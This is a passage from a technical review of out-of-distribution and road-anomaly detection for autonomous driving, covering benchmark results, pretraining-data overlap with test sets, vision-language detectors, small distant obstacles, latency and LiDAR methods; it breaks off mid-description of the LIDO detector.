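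The challenge drew nearly 100 submissions, and their semantic and OOD scores were uncorrelated ($R = -0.05$). The submissions were not independent, since teams entered several versions of the same network, but the result is still a reason not to infer one ability from the other. The winning network, a DINOv2 model with a simple output layer, scored 69.8 on semantics and 88.1 on OOD. When the winning team used a larger DINOv2 with a Mask2Former output stage, the OOD score rose to 92.1 but the semantic score fell to 49.7. That version labelled known classes slightly more accurately, but its semantic score fell because its confidence was a poor indicator of its mistakes.

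Some of this tension may come from the scoring, which uses a single confidence value for two purposes. If a network mislabels a car in an image with an inserted object, low confidence on the car improves the semantic score but counts as a false alarm in the OOD score.

More varied training data did not solve the problem. Teams in a second track could train on up to six other driving datasets as well as Cityscapes, but their best index was 62.6, compared with 77.9 for the best network trained on Cityscapes alone.

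### Should a monitor warn about fog?

Researchers disagree about whether an alarm in fog is a mistake. *Generalize or Detect?* counts it as one because fog adds no new object to the scene. In *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025) consider the alarm correct, because their monitor should warn of any input unlike the training data, whatever the cause. A pretrained model turns each whole image into one list of features, and a density model estimates how common those features are among the Cityscapes training images.

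To show why such warnings are useful, Keser and colleagues tested networks trained on Cityscapes with street images from India. One network had an mIoU of 43.58 on all the images, 46.86 on the half that the monitor rated most familiar, and 49.38 on the most familiar quarter. Unfamiliar images therefore lead to more errors, but the 5.8-point gain requires excluding three quarters of the images, and a vehicle cannot avoid that much of the road.

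The monitor's ability to detect *objects* is harder to judge. At a threshold that accepts 95% of Cityscapes images as familiar, the monitor with the best pretrained model accepted 16% of Lost and Found images and none from RoadObstacle21. But these images also show different streets, and the monitor may have reacted to those. A fair test would include the same streets without the objects. The images with objects inserted into Cityscapes scenes come closer to such a test. The monitor accepted only 2% of them, though it could have picked up traces of the editing.

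Other scores respond to weather but not to objects. GradNorm, which uses the size of a network's gradients, had an AUROC of 98% on images with heavy artificial fog and 45% on those with inserted objects, slightly worse than guessing. A method can therefore do well at "out-of-distribution detection" by detecting only changes in the weather.

The choice of detector depends on what the vehicle does with the alarm. A general monitor suits decisions about the whole drive, such as slowing down, handing control to a person or saving a recording for later training. These responses are sensible even when the cause is fog. Emergency braking and steering need a detector that reacts only to objects and locates them, because braking for every wet patch would be dangerous.

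A vehicle should not rely solely on an object-only detector, however. The better the detector ignores darkness, the less useful its anomaly score is for catching unreliable labels for known classes, which are common at night. A vehicle could run it alongside a detector that responds to changed conditions and keep their outputs separate. ATTA already computes a probability of domain shift for each image, but uses it only to correct the network. The vehicle could also slow down when that probability is high.

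## Are the test objects still unseen by models pretrained on web data?

Many newer detectors start from a pretrained model such as DINOv2 or CLIP, which was trained on well over a hundred million images, most of them from the web. These models have probably processed thousands of pictures of sofas and elephants during pretraining. A sofa on a test road still fits none of the detector's known classes, but it is hardly new to the network.

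### Three meanings of "unseen"

An object can be unseen in three senses:

- It fits none of the known classes.
- It appears in none of the driving images in the training set.
- It appears in nothing that any part of the network learned from, including pretraining images, captions and stand-in unknowns.

An elephant is presumably unseen in all three senses for a network trained only on Cityscapes. Building the same network on CLIP doesn't change the first two, but the elephant is almost certainly no longer unseen in the third.

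Chan and colleagues use only Cityscapes to judge whether a test object is unseen. SegmentMeIfYouCan therefore guarantees that its objects are unseen in the first sense and mostly in the second, though things like cows may appear in void regions. No benchmark can guarantee the third sense for every detector, because that depends on the developer's choice of pretrained model. The problem is older than CLIP. Segmentation networks commonly start from weights trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that includes many animals and household objects.

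*Can Pre-trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?* (2023) uses the term "PT-OOD" (pre-trained out-of-distribution) for test data that lies outside the class list but resembles the pretraining data. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) explains that such data complicates testing because a pretrained model's drop in performance on the test set reflects how far the test images are from the training and pretraining images combined, rather than from the training images alone, as it did before pretraining. The survey calls designing a fair test under these conditions a fundamental open problem. Training every large model from scratch would solve it but would be very expensive.

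### Stand-ins that match the test objects

The most direct overlap comes from stand-in unknowns, which developers usually take from COCO. The 80 kinds of object labelled in COCO include all twelve that Fishyscapes Static pastes into its streets, from airplanes to TV monitors. A detector trained on COCO cut-outs in Cityscapes streets may therefore be tested on the same kinds of object, pasted into the same kind of street. Shared object types and traces of pasting may explain why RbA gained more from stand-ins on Fishyscapes Static than on real photographs.

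COCO's classes cover only some of the objects in RoadObstacle21. COCO has a teddy bear class, which covers some of the stuffed toys, but no class for sleighs or tree stumps.

*Real time dense anomaly detection by learning on synthetic negative data* (2023) warns that stand-ins related to the test objects can inflate scores, and generates artificial ones to try to avoid this bias. Shoeb and colleagues also warn that too much exposure to outliers could make a detector overgeneralise and become worse at separating unseen objects from ordinary ones.

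A developer could measure the effect by removing every elephant from the COCO images, retraining the detector and scoring it on elephants alone. If the score barely changed, the detector would have learned something more general than how to recognize 80 extra kinds of object.

### Test photographs that were already online

OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and captions from the internet, and the photographs in RoadAnomaly21 also come from the web. About a third of these photographs come from a collection published in 2019, two years before CLIP, so they were online early enough to be in its training data. OpenAI has not published that data, so outsiders cannot check whether it includes them.

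Keeping the test labels private does not prevent models from learning from the test images during pretraining. DINOv2 needs no labels, and CLIP needs only a caption, which may well include the word "elephant" if the photograph shows an elephant on a road. However, pretraining would not reveal which pixels count as anomalous, and one photograph among 400 million probably has little influence. Seeing many other pictures of elephants is likely to matter more.

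Staged photographs are less likely to be in pretraining data, at least at first. Chan and colleagues took 222 of the RoadObstacle21 images themselves, so web collections made before the photographs were taken cannot include them. But anyone can now download the images, and later pretraining collections may include them.

### What DINOv2 learned from

Keser and colleagues write that Cityscapes and ACDC, the bad-weather dataset, belong to DINOv2's training corpus. The dataset tables in *DINOv2* (2023) do not support this. ACDC is not listed, and the 2,975 Cityscapes training images served only as a pattern for finding similar pictures on the web. The process had four steps:

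1. Software removed near-duplicates from 1.3 billion web images, which left 1.1 billion.
2. It discarded images that were too similar to the datasets on which the team planned to evaluate DINOv2, including Cityscapes. This left 744 million.
3. It sorted the web images into 100,000 clusters by appearance.
4. It took 10,000 images from each cluster that matched more than three Cityscapes images.

The last step found 1.39 million images, which implies 139 matching clusters, and the team kept one million of those images. DINOv2 therefore learned from a million web images that resemble Cityscapes, but not from Cityscapes itself. The corpus also contains 1.4 million images from Mapillary's street-level collection.

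Street images like these make ordinary roads more familiar, but the rest of the corpus matters more to whether the test objects leaked into training. About 112 million of the full corpus's 142 million images (79%) come from ImageNet or were selected because they resemble ImageNet pictures. Up to two million more resemble images in Pascal VOC, the source of the objects in Fishyscapes Static. The second step also protected only DINOv2's own evaluation datasets, which did not include Fishyscapes or SegmentMeIfYouCan, so nothing in the process would have removed a photograph that later appeared in RoadAnomaly21.

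*Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (2025) describes the corpus as closely aligned with classic vision tests. *Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception* (2026) selects most of its 160.75 million images in a similar way, again starting from datasets that include Cityscapes and VOC.

### Does the training data explain the good results?

Keser and colleagues address the objection that leaked test data could explain the success of their monitors, which assess whole images. They argue that the varied web images used to train CLIP differ fundamentally from driving images taken with a calibrated, front-facing camera. Grounding DINO, a pretrained object detector that takes text prompts, was not trained on any of their test datasets. CLIP and Grounding DINO gave the best results, ahead of DINOv2, which they believe was trained on Cityscapes and ACDC. They conclude that the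 models' architecture and features explain the results, not overlapping data.

The table shows the share of images with unseen objects that each monitor wrongly accepted as familiar, with the threshold set to accept 95% of ordinary Cityscapes images. Each figure is the lowest reported for that model across settings.

| Source of the features | Lost and Found | Objects inserted into Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|
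| Grounding DINO | 16% | 2% |
| CLIP | 23% | 43% |
| DINOv2 | 30% | 63% |
| Grounding DINO's backbone, trained on ImageNet | 44% | 53% |
| Autoencoder trained only on Cityscapes | 56% | – |

Two problems weaken the reply. Its comparison treats DINOv2 as the model with a data leak, but DINOv2 did not train on Cityscapes or ACDC. CLIP's training data is private, so the claim that it contains no test images is inferred from what web pictures usually look like. That inference is reasonable for Lost and Found, whose images come from a research car. It would not hold for RoadAnomaly21, but Keser and colleagues used only the obstacle track of SegmentMeIfYouCan, which does not include that dataset.

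The reply also addresses whether test photographs leaked into the training data, but not whether the model had trained on similar objects. Grounding DINO was trained on COCO, Objects365 and Open Images, in which people have marked and named many kinds of everyday objects, so it can recognize a crate even if none of the test images were in its training data.

The best evidence on architecture is the model in the fourth row of the table, which has the same type of backbone as Grounding DINO but accepts 53% of the images with inserted objects, while Grounding DINO accepts 2%. Architecture therefore doesn't explain the gap, but the training data and the training task both differed, and either or both could. Elsewhere in the paper, Keser and colleagues credit "diverse training objectives and broader data exposure".

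The autoencoder, which compresses and reconstructs images, is the only network in the table for which the test objects are likely to be unseen in all three senses. It did worst on Lost and Found, but it is also much simpler than the others, so this is only weak evidence that detection becomes harder when the objects are truly new.

### What pretraining achieves by itself

A network can fail to flag an unknown object even if its pretraining data included similar ones. The DINOv2 network that Shoeb and colleagues tested on RoadObstacle21 had an AuPRC of 42.73 with either max logit or entropy. Adding COCO objects as stand-ins for unknown ones raised it to 81.51. DINOv2 had probably processed plenty of toys and furniture, but max logit and entropy use only the outputs for the 19 known classes, so much of that knowledge is lost.

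PixOOD, which works directly with DINOv2's features, does even better on the same track without any stand-ins, so how a detector uses the features can matter as much as the pretraining. The best pretrained model also depends on the task. Shoeb and colleagues report that DINOv2's features worked better than CLIP's in the pixel-level likelihood-ratio detector, while Keser and colleagues found that CLIP's worked better for whole images.

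*Training-Free Out-Of-Distribution Segmentation With Foundation Models* tests how far a pretrained backbone gets with very simple rules. "Training-free" means that it adds no training on anomalies, since the network itself has already trained on Cityscapes. The method has three steps:

1. It takes features from the third of InternImage's four blocks and groups them into five clusters per image. Most images contain four or five kinds of known thing, and the extra cluster is meant to catch anything unexpected.
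2. It marks every pixel whose highest raw score is below 1.5.
3. It flags a whole cluster if more than 30% of its pixels carry this mark.

Even the larger InternImage reached an AuPRC of only 50.02 on RoadAnomaly. A nearest-neighbour method in the same comparison, also without anomaly training, reached 85.60, so the simple clustering probably fails to use much of the information in the features. Five clusters suit an image with a large animal, but a small crate would probably end up in the same cluster as the road.

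### Using language to recognise what is normal

CLIP has one encoder that turns images into vectors and another that does the same for text. Training moves an image's vector closer to the vector for its caption and away from the vectors for other captions. A detector can then measure how well part of a street scene fits a word such as "road" or "car" by computing the cosine similarity between their vectors.

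*VL-Anomaly*, by He and colleagues, uses these similarities mainly to prevent false alarms on familiar things such as oddly coloured clouds. It works in three steps:

1. For each of the 19 known classes, it builds a text prompt from the class name and several learned vectors that take the place of ordinary words.
2. During training, it moves the features of each pixel and each Mask2Former query towards the text vector of the correct class.
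3. At test time, it computes three scores for each class $k$: the segmentation network's confidence, the similarity between the pixel's features and the prompt, and the similarity between the whole image and the prompt.

The anomaly score is

$$S = 1 - \max_k \left(0.7\, S_{\text{conf}}^{(k)} + 0.2\, S_{\text{text}}^{(k)} + 0.1\, S_{\text{img}}^{(k)}\right)$$

Suppose the network is 50% confident that a cloud is sky and 50% confident that a sofa is a car. Confidence alone cannot separate them. If the two similarities are 0.9 and 0.8 for the cloud but 0.2 and 0.3 for the sofa, the cloud's anomaly score is 0.39 and the sofa's is 0.58. The whole-image similarity is the same at every pixel, so it can make a class more or less plausible but cannot locate an object.

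The results show no clear benefit from language. On RoadAnomaly, VL-Anomaly has an AuPRC of 79.2 and an FPR95 of 12.9%, compared with 79.7 and 13.2% for Mask2Anomaly, which uses no text. VL-Anomaly's score of 95.1 on RoadAnomaly21 was probably measured on the ten public images. VL-Anomaly also trains on COCO objects as stand-ins for anomalies, so the kinds of objects it is tested on may have appeared in both CLIP's pretraining data and COCO.

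Yan and Elger use CLIP to check gaps in the road mask, which could be debris or a car. Their detector crops each gap and compares the crop with 19 prompts, such as "a photo of a normal car on the road". If CLIP gives a known class a confidence above 0.8, the gap gets an anomaly score of 0.05. Otherwise it gets 0.99.

CLIP's confidences come from a softmax over the prompts, so there is again no built-in "none of these" option. With only 19 prompts, all for known classes, a sofa's probability must be divided among those classes, and one of them could exceed 0.8. Yan and Elger can add broad prompts such as "something unusual in a driving scene" to take some of that probability. The check also cannot recover an object that the road mask covers, because CLIP receives only the gaps in the mask.

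### Giving the object a name

*Clipomaly*, the detector in *Language-Guided Open-World Anomaly Segmentation*, also tries to identify the object. This could matter to a vehicle, since, as Shoeb and colleagues point out, avoiding an animal calls for a different response from avoiding lost cargo. Clipomaly works in five steps:

1. A version of CLIP adapted to Cityscapes compares every part of the image with the names of the 19 known classes. The entropy of the result shows where no single class fits well.
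2. The most certain 10% of pixels become examples of "known" and the least certain 10% become examples of "unknown". An algorithm called Graph Cut then divides the image between the two.
3. A separate image-tagging model suggests names for things in the picture. A lighter version picks likely words from a dictionary instead.
4. Clipomaly tries each name as a twentieth class. The dictionary version keeps the name whose region best overlaps the unknown area from step 2. The version with the tagging model skips this comparison and ranks the names by the average similarity inside each name's own region.
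5. A segmentation network labels the image again with the extended list. Every pixel that gets the new name counts as unseen.

On RoadAnomaly, Clipomaly reaches an AuPRC of 84.7 and an FPR95 of 14.9% with the tagging model, compared with 76.5 and 27.4% with the dictionary. However, the tagging model may be too slow for a vehicle. UNO without stand-ins has a slightly lower AuPRC (82.4) than the tagging version but a better FPR95 (9.2%). On the hidden RoadAnomaly21 test set, Clipomaly ranked sixth by AuPRC.

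In the dictionary version, the second step always selects the "least certain" 10% of pixels, even on an empty road. The last step may return those pixels to a known class, but a benchmark with an unseen object in every image is a poor test of this. Small objects are also difficult for this version. Obstacles fill only 0.12% of the average RoadObstacle21 image, so most of the "unknown" examples there would be something else. *Language-Guided Open-World Anomaly Segmentation* argues that false alarms matter less in this method because the pixels still receive a meaningful label. That is true if the label is "manhole cover" and the vehicle's software treats manhole covers as safe to drive over.

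Clipomaly's results table lists it as using no out-of-distribution data because it received no labelled examples of anomalies. But it can label a sofa only because its pretrained models had already learned to associate sofas with the word. If an object had no name, or was missing from CLIP's training data, Clipomaly could at best find the region and assign the closest word in its vocabulary.

### Asking a general vision-language model

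General vision-language models answer questions about an image in words, so they need no list of known classes. Ronecker, Foutter and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection*, compared GPT-4o with two detectors that use DINOv2 features. Both detectors store features from ordinary drives and flag anything whose features are too far from all the stored ones. One compares small square patches, and the other first outlines each object and averages the features inside it.

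The test scenes come from the CARLA simulator. Some contain strange objects, such as a robot on the road, and others combine familiar things in misleading ways, such as a truck carrying traffic lights or a billboard showing a stop sign. Each cell gives the share of anomalous frames the system flagged, followed by its false alarm rate.

| Scene | GPT-4o | DINOv2, patches | DINOv2, whole objects |
|---|---|---|---|
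| Strange object | 62% / 8% | 57% / 33% | 37% / 18% |
| Traffic lights on a truck | 30% / 6% | 37% / 38% | 54% / 17% |
| Stop sign on a billboard | 12% / 3% | 4% / 33% | 17% / 11% |

GPT-4o did best on strange objects, the case closest to the benchmarks for unseen objects, and raised few false alarms. It still missed 38% of the frames with strange objects. The patch-based detector caught nearly as many of these frames as GPT-4o, but gave a false alarm on a third of ordinary frames, often because of unusual buildings or vegetation.

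These results are a poor guide to current models, because the tested version of GPT-4o dates from November 2024 and the images were simulated. Ronecker and colleagues also point out that large models can take several seconds to produce an answer. A car at 50 km/h travels about 14 metres in each of those seconds.

### Does prior exposure make the test invalid?

Prior exposure is a serious flaw in a benchmark meant to show that a detector can handle entirely new kinds of objects. If a model has already learned about elephants, its score on elephants is no evidence of how it would handle an object that appears in no photograph. But a vehicle can use the same pretrained model that was tested. If the model detects sofas on the road because it was trained on many pictures of furniture, that training can help it in traffic too. On this view, broad pretraining helps with novelty by reducing the number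 of objects that are new to the model.

The second argument is strong for the debris that causes crashes. Tires, furniture and mattresses are missing from the Cityscapes classes but common on the web. So probably few real road hazards are unseen in the third sense, although a shredded tire may look very different from the tires in most photographs.

Testing on photographs that were in the pretraining data is harder to defend, because a vehicle will never encounter those exact images. If only the kinds of object are familiar, the score is still valid but supports a narrower claim. A high score on RoadAnomaly21 is good evidence that a detector can find large, recognisable objects that Cityscapes does not label, but weak evidence that it can find stranger ones.

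In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) found that older tests of robustness to image distortions could no longer show whether web-scale models generalise better or had been trained on the same distortions. They designed six new distortions that even web-scale collections should not contain. These significantly challenged current models, but the best models matched or outperformed the best human observers. Broad pretraining can evidently help with novelty, at least when the image quality is new but the object is familiar.

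A comparable test for roads would need objects that nobody has photographed, such as custom-built odd shapes, placed in the same streets as ordinary debris. Existing benchmarks could also report separate scores for objects with and without a COCO class. A large gap would show that a detector depends heavily on having seen similar objects in training.

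## Do detectors find small, distant and separate objects in time to react?

A car travelling at 100 km/h covers 27.8 metres every second. If it takes one second to react and then brakes at 7 m/s², its stopping distance is

$$vt + \frac{v^2}{2a} = 27.8 \times 1 + \frac{27.8^2}{2 \times 7} \approx 83 \text{ metres}$$

An object of height $h$ at distance $d$ appears $fh/d$ pixels tall, where $f$ is the camera's focal length in pixels. With a focal length of 2,260 pixels, a crate 20 cm high at 83 metres appears about 5.4 pixels tall (2,260 × 0.2 / 83). If the crate is as wide as it is high, it covers about 30 pixels. A detector that needs more pixels than that will find the crate too late for the car to stop.

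Most test objects look much larger. In the cleaned version of Lost and Found, the average obstacle covers 0.08% of the image, or about 1,700 pixels. The crate would cover that many pixels in the example camera's image at a distance of 11 metres.

### What the size limits mean in metres

SegmentMeIfYouCan's default procedure deletes predictions below a minimum size, and Rai and colleagues removed labelled obstacles below a minimum size from their video tests. For each limit, the table gives the distance at which the 20 cm crate would shrink to that size in the example camera's image. The last column gives the highest speed from which the car could stop within that distance.

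| Size limit | Where it applies | Distance to the crate | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 pixels | SegmentMeIfYouCan, obstacle track | 64 m | 85 km/h |
| 225 pixels | Lost and Found and Street Obstacle Sequences, as used by Rai and colleagues | 30 m | 53 km/h |
| 500 pixels | SegmentMeIfYouCan, anomaly track | 20 m | 40 km/h |

A car travelling at 100 km/h that first detected the crate at 64 metres would still hit it at about 59 km/h. These benchmarks are therefore more informative about driving at city speeds than at motorway speeds.

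SegmentMeIfYouCan's filter removes few correct detections. When Chan and colleagues scored Maximized Entropy and SynBoost without the filter, each detector missed as many obstacles as with it at an overlap threshold of 0.5, but false alarms rose from 158 to 758 for Maximized Entropy and from 363 to 1,432 for SynBoost. The filter removed slightly more correct detections on the Fishyscapes images from Lost and Found, where SynBoost missed 107 of 165 objects with it and 97 without it.

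### Results by object size

Chan and colleagues divided the labelled objects in each track into eight size groups. The overlap between prediction and object rose with the object's size, and detectors often failed to flag even one pixel of the smallest objects.

*A Dataset for Semantic Segmentation in the Presence of Unknowns* (Laskar and colleagues, 2025) reports results for newer detectors on images from Indian roads. An object counts as an anomaly only if it is within two metres of the road and likely to damage a vehicle or change its path. The table shows F1 by object size on the paper's still images.

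| Detector | Smallest | Small | Large | Very large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNO | 28.5 | 51.1 | 77.8 | 68.3 |
| PixOOD | 22.4 | 43.6 | 51.2 | 20.3 |
| JSRNet | 21.3 | 27.9 | 35.9 | 5.0 |
| RbA without stand-ins | 16.7 | 36.2 | 69.7 | 66.7 |
| RbA with stand-ins | 11.9 | 32.7 | 71.4 | 69.9 |

All five detectors do much worse on the smallest objects than on large ones. PixOOD and JSRNet, which score pixels or small patches, beat both versions of RbA on the smallest objects but do badly on very large ones. On video frames, JSRNet scores 33.5 on the smallest objects, just below UNO's 35.2. A detector's overall score is therefore a poor measure of how well it finds distant debris.

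Training on stand-ins does not reliably help with the smallest objects either. It lowered RbA's F1 on them from 16.7 to 11.9, but raised the F1 of EAM, another mask-based detector, from 12.1 to 17.2.

### Finding each object separately

*OoDIS* relabelled 275 test images from Fishyscapes, 100 from RoadAnomaly21 and 412 from RoadObstacle21 to test whether detectors can separate neighbouring objects, such as stacked boxes. In RoadObstacle21, the count rose from 388 connected patches to 557 objects, although some of the increase probably comes from 85 night and extreme-weather images that the original count left out. The scoring includes objects as small as 10 pixels, so it would include the crate at 83 metres.

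OoDIS tested three methods:

- *U3HS* finds regions where the network is uncertain and groups their pixels by learned features. It uses no stand-in unknowns.
- *Mask2Anomaly* treats each connected patch of high anomaly scores as an object, then discards patches that overlap too much with known objects.
- *UGainS* picks widely spaced points in the regions that RbA flags, and the Segment Anything Model outlines an object around each point.

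The table gives their instance average precision, overall and by object size in pixels.

| Method | Overall | Under 1,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 | Over 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UGainS | 25.2 | 8.5 | 34.4 | 17.4 |
| Mask2Anomaly | 13.7 | 1.3 | 30.3 | 32.2 |
| U3HS | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

For the example camera, the crate is in the smallest size group beyond 14 metres. UGainS leads overall mainly because of these small objects, since Mask2Anomaly is close behind on medium-sized objects and well ahead on large ones. Crowded scenes are also difficult. UGainS scores about 27 on both Fishyscapes and RoadObstacle21, but only 11.4 on RoadAnomaly21, where one flock can contain dozens of sheep.

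Detectors may have noticed more small objects than these low scores suggest, because instance average precision requires an overlap of at least 50%, which is hard to reach when an object is only a few pixels wide. If a detector draws a 5-by-5-pixel box one pixel too far right and one pixel too low, the overlap is 16 pixels out of the 34 that the box and the object cover together, or 47%. The benchmark counts that as a miss, but the box would be accurate enough for a car to start braking. At the 50% threshold alone, UGainS scores 19.9 on objects under 1,000 pixels, compared with 8.5 when the average includes stricter thresholds.

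### Does a vehicle need separate objects?

OoDIS separates objects so that a vehicle can track them, while Chan and colleagues care mainly about which areas to avoid. Their view is convincing for debris that lies still, but less so for animals. If two boxes side by side block the lane, the car should slow down whether the detector outlines one patch or two. But if two sheep stand together and one walks into the next lane, a detector that merges them outputs a single patch that gets wider, which planning software could mistake for one object coming closer. With separate outlines, the software can estimate each sheep's speed and direction. A merged patch may also cover a gap that the car could safely drive through.

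A vehicle could therefore start braking as soon as it detects a region, then distinguish the individual objects in it as it gets closer and they cover more pixels. Neither benchmark tests this combination.

Knowing an object's category could also help predict its movement. *Open-World Panoptic Segmentation* (2024) introduced PANIC, a test set with labels for both individual objects and their categories. It has 800 driving images with 58 unknown categories, including forklifts, electric scooters and recumbent bicycles.

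### Do several frames help?

A vehicle's camera records continuously, so a detector could use earlier frames to confirm a faint object or dismiss a brief false alarm. The 20 Street Obstacle Sequences, the staged videos by Maag and colleagues, are suited to testing this because each obstacle keeps its own label from frame to frame. The videos were recorded at 25 frames per second and every eighth frame is labeled, which gives about three labeled frames per second.

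Rai and colleagues adapted these sequences, along with Lost and Found, an Indian dataset and Apolloscape, into four video benchmarks. They compared nine single-image detectors, two existing video networks and two video detectors of their own. The better of their two detectors, CC-SAM2, builds on SAM 2, a pretrained video version of the Segment Anything Model that stores information from earlier frames. They kept SAM 2's weights fixed and trained a new output stage to recognise the known classes. A pixel gets a high anomaly score if it fits none of these classes.

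They also measured consistency over time. Their score takes the pixels that belong to an obstacle in *every* frame of a clip and calculates the share that the detector flagged in every frame. It does the same for the background and takes the harmonic mean of the two shares, so a detector that flags everything scores poorly. The table shows results for two image detectors and CC-SAM2.

| Test set | Detector | AuPRC | FPR95 | Mean F1 | Consistency |
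|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost and Found | Max logit | 10.4 | 36.1% | 44.3 | 52.1 |
| Lost and Found | RbA | 43.0 | 94.4% | 7.5 | 36.5 |
| Lost and Found | CC-SAM2 | 57.8 | 6.2% | 14.7 | 54.2 |
| Street Obstacle Sequences | Max logit | 74.4 | 21.0% | 31.4 | 60.2 |
| Street Obstacle Sequences | RbA | 86.2 | 7.7% | 7.5 | 44.7 |
| Street Obstacle Sequences | CC-SAM2 | 79.2 | 3.7% | 28.1 | 43.3 |

CC-SAM2 has the lowest FPR95 on all four benchmarks, which Rai and colleagues credit to its use of several frames. But they did not test it on single frames, and its pretrained backbone differs from those of the image detectors. On the Street Obstacle Sequences, it is less consistent than max logit, which processes every frame separately. On the long Apolloscape videos, its consistency score is the best but only 8.3, and its AuPRC is 2.1.

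The most direct evidence comes from changing the number of frames that CC-SAM2 receives at once. On the Street Obstacle Sequences, AuPRC fell from 65.3 with two frames to 42.6 with four and 16.9 with eight. FPR95 improved slightly with four frames, from 3.5% to 2.7%, but rose to 6.1% with eight. Rai and colleagues plausibly suggest that frames a third of a second apart have too little in common, and they expect longer clips to help at higher frame rates, but they did not test this.

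The consistency score also makes small objects harder to judge. It compares the same pixel positions in every frame, without correcting for the car's movement. If a crate 5 pixels wide shifts by 6 pixels between frames, it doesn't occupy any of the same positions in both, so there are no pixels on the crate to compare.

It is still unclear how much detectors gain from using several frames instead of one. Even *DriveOSS*, one of the newest benchmarks, tests single frames and leaves sequences to future work.

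### What delay costs

The one-second reaction time in the stopping example has to cover everything from the camera's exposure to the start of braking, including the detector's running time. Using past frames adds only computing time, but using later frames to confirm an object also means waiting for them. If a car requires detections in three consecutive frames at 25 frames per second, it waits another 80 milliseconds and travels 2.2 metres at 100 km/h. At the three frames per second in Rai and colleagues' test, the same rule would add 0.64 seconds and about 18 metres.

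Tian, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Latency-aware Road Anomaly Segmentation in Videos*, included running time in the score. They recorded ten-second videos at 60 frames per second in the CARLA simulator and placed objects 10 to 50 metres ahead of the car. If a detector takes half a second to process a frame, its prediction is compared with the correct labels for half a second after that frame. The table shows how this affects scores on their original simulated images.

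| Detector | Time per frame | AuPRC, delay ignored | AuPRC, delay counted | FPR95, delay ignored | FPR95, delay counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPL | 19 ms | 64.7 | 61.8 | 5.0% | 9.9% |
| DenseHybrid | 22 ms | 38.1 | 33.3 | 4.9% | 20.7% |
| SML, a form of max logit | 33 ms | 67.4 | 63.8 | 9.0% | 11.1% |
| PEBAL | 587 ms | 52.5 | 16.7 | 7.1% | 63.7% |

PEBAL has a lower FPR95 than SML when delay is ignored, but a far higher one when it is counted. Speed does not explain every difference, because DenseHybrid is faster than SML and its FPR95 still rises far more.

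Tian and colleagues acknowledge that their score is more sensitive to nearby objects, which move further across the image. This is a serious limitation at motorway speeds. A car at 100 km/h travels 16 metres in 587 milliseconds. In that time, the distance to the crate falls from 83 to 67 metres, but the crate's height in the image grows only from about 5 to 7 pixels. An old outline may still overlap it well, so the score falls little, even though the car has used more than half of its reaction time. A more useful test would record how far away an obstacle is when the detector's alarm becomes available, and whether the car could still stop.

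Faster software can remove most of the delay. de Martino and colleagues moved PixOOD's final scoring stage from the main processor to the graphics processor and compiled the whole detector for the hardware. On an Nvidia Jetson AGX Orin, a computer small enough to build into a vehicle, the time per image, excluding image loading, fell from 240 to 13 milliseconds. A car at 100 km/h would travel 0.4 metres during processing instead of 6.7 metres.

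This speed required shrinking the images to 640 pixels across. Shrinking a 2,048-pixel image that much would leave the distant crate less than 2 pixels tall, while the network processes the image in patches of 14 by 14 pixels. De Martino and colleagues used full-size images for their Lost and Found test and did not measure accuracy on roads at the smaller size. They did measure it on railway scenes with artificially added obstacles, where reducing the images from 1,792 to 640 pixels lowered AuPRC from 43.6 to 39.5 with DINOv2 features, but from 56.8 to 10.6 with features from its successor, DINOv3, which uses larger patches. At 896 pixels, the DINOv2 version had an AuPRC of 46.8 and took 28 milliseconds, within the 40 milliseconds available at 25 frames per second. But even at that size, the crate at 83 metres would be only about 2 pixels tall.

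## Does LiDAR detect unseen objects better than cameras?

There are good reasons to expect LiDAR to be better than cameras at finding objects outside the known classes. A laser pulse reflects off a crate even if no network has been trained to recognise crates, so LiDAR measures the crate's shape and position directly, while a camera detector has to work from colour and texture. LiDAR also works in poor light.

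But a LiDAR scan is much coarser than an image. The sensor in *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* spreads 128 beams over a vertical angle of 45 degrees. If the beams are evenly spaced, they are about 6 cm apart at 10 metres, so three rows of points hit a crate 20 cm high. At 50 metres they are 31 cm apart, so at most one row hits the crate. At that distance, the crate would still be about 9 pixels tall in an image from the example camera, which has a focal length of 2,260 pixels.

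Most LiDAR detectors, like most camera detectors, start from a segmentation network trained on known classes, and they can inherit its mistakes. They don't simply look for anything solid on the road.

### The STU benchmark

The car used to record STU carried a LiDAR that scans ten times a second and eight cameras that give a 360-degree view. The 19 public validation sequences contain 1,960 scans, and the 51 closed test sequences contain 8,022. Most of the objects are less than a metre tall.

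*ReinSeg* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) reports that 87,499 of the 193.9 million LiDAR points in the validation set, or about one in 2,200, lie on unseen objects.

The first baselines were image methods adapted to Mask4Former-3D, a LiDAR network that predicts masks much as Mask2Former does. An ensemble of three networks did best on the test set, with an AuPRC of 5.17% and an AUROC of 86.74%. A void classifier had an AuPRC of 3.92%, and max logit had 0.95%. RbA had an AuPRC of 0.81%, compared with 95.12% on the camera images of RoadObstacle21.

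In one scan, the network labels a chair on the road "other vehicle" with high confidence. Large unseen objects were often mislabeled as vehicles or pedestrians in this way, and a detector that relies on low confidence will miss them. The ensemble probably did better because its networks sometimes made different predictions for such objects, even when each was confident. On the camera images of SegmentMeIfYouCan, however, an ensemble did worse than max softmax.

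### LIDO: measuring distance from the known classes

Mosco, Fusaro and Pretto (2026), in *Learning to Identify Out-of-Distribution Objects for 3D LiDAR Anomaly Segmentation*, designed a detector for LiDAR instead of adapting one from images. LIDO computes features for every point and passes them to two branches. Training uses only known classes:

1. The first branch learns to label the points. For each class, LIDO averages the features of all correctly labelled points, giving more weight to confident ones. The result is the class's *prototype*.
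2. In the next round of training, a prototype loss pulls the features of each point towards the prototype of its class.
3. In the second branch, a *contrastive loss* pulls the average features of each class towards its own prototype and away from those of other classes.
4. An *objectosphere loss* penalises the second branch if the feature vector of a known point is too short. An unfamiliar shape should activate the branch only weakly and get a shorter vector.

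The anomaly score averages the evidence from the two branches:

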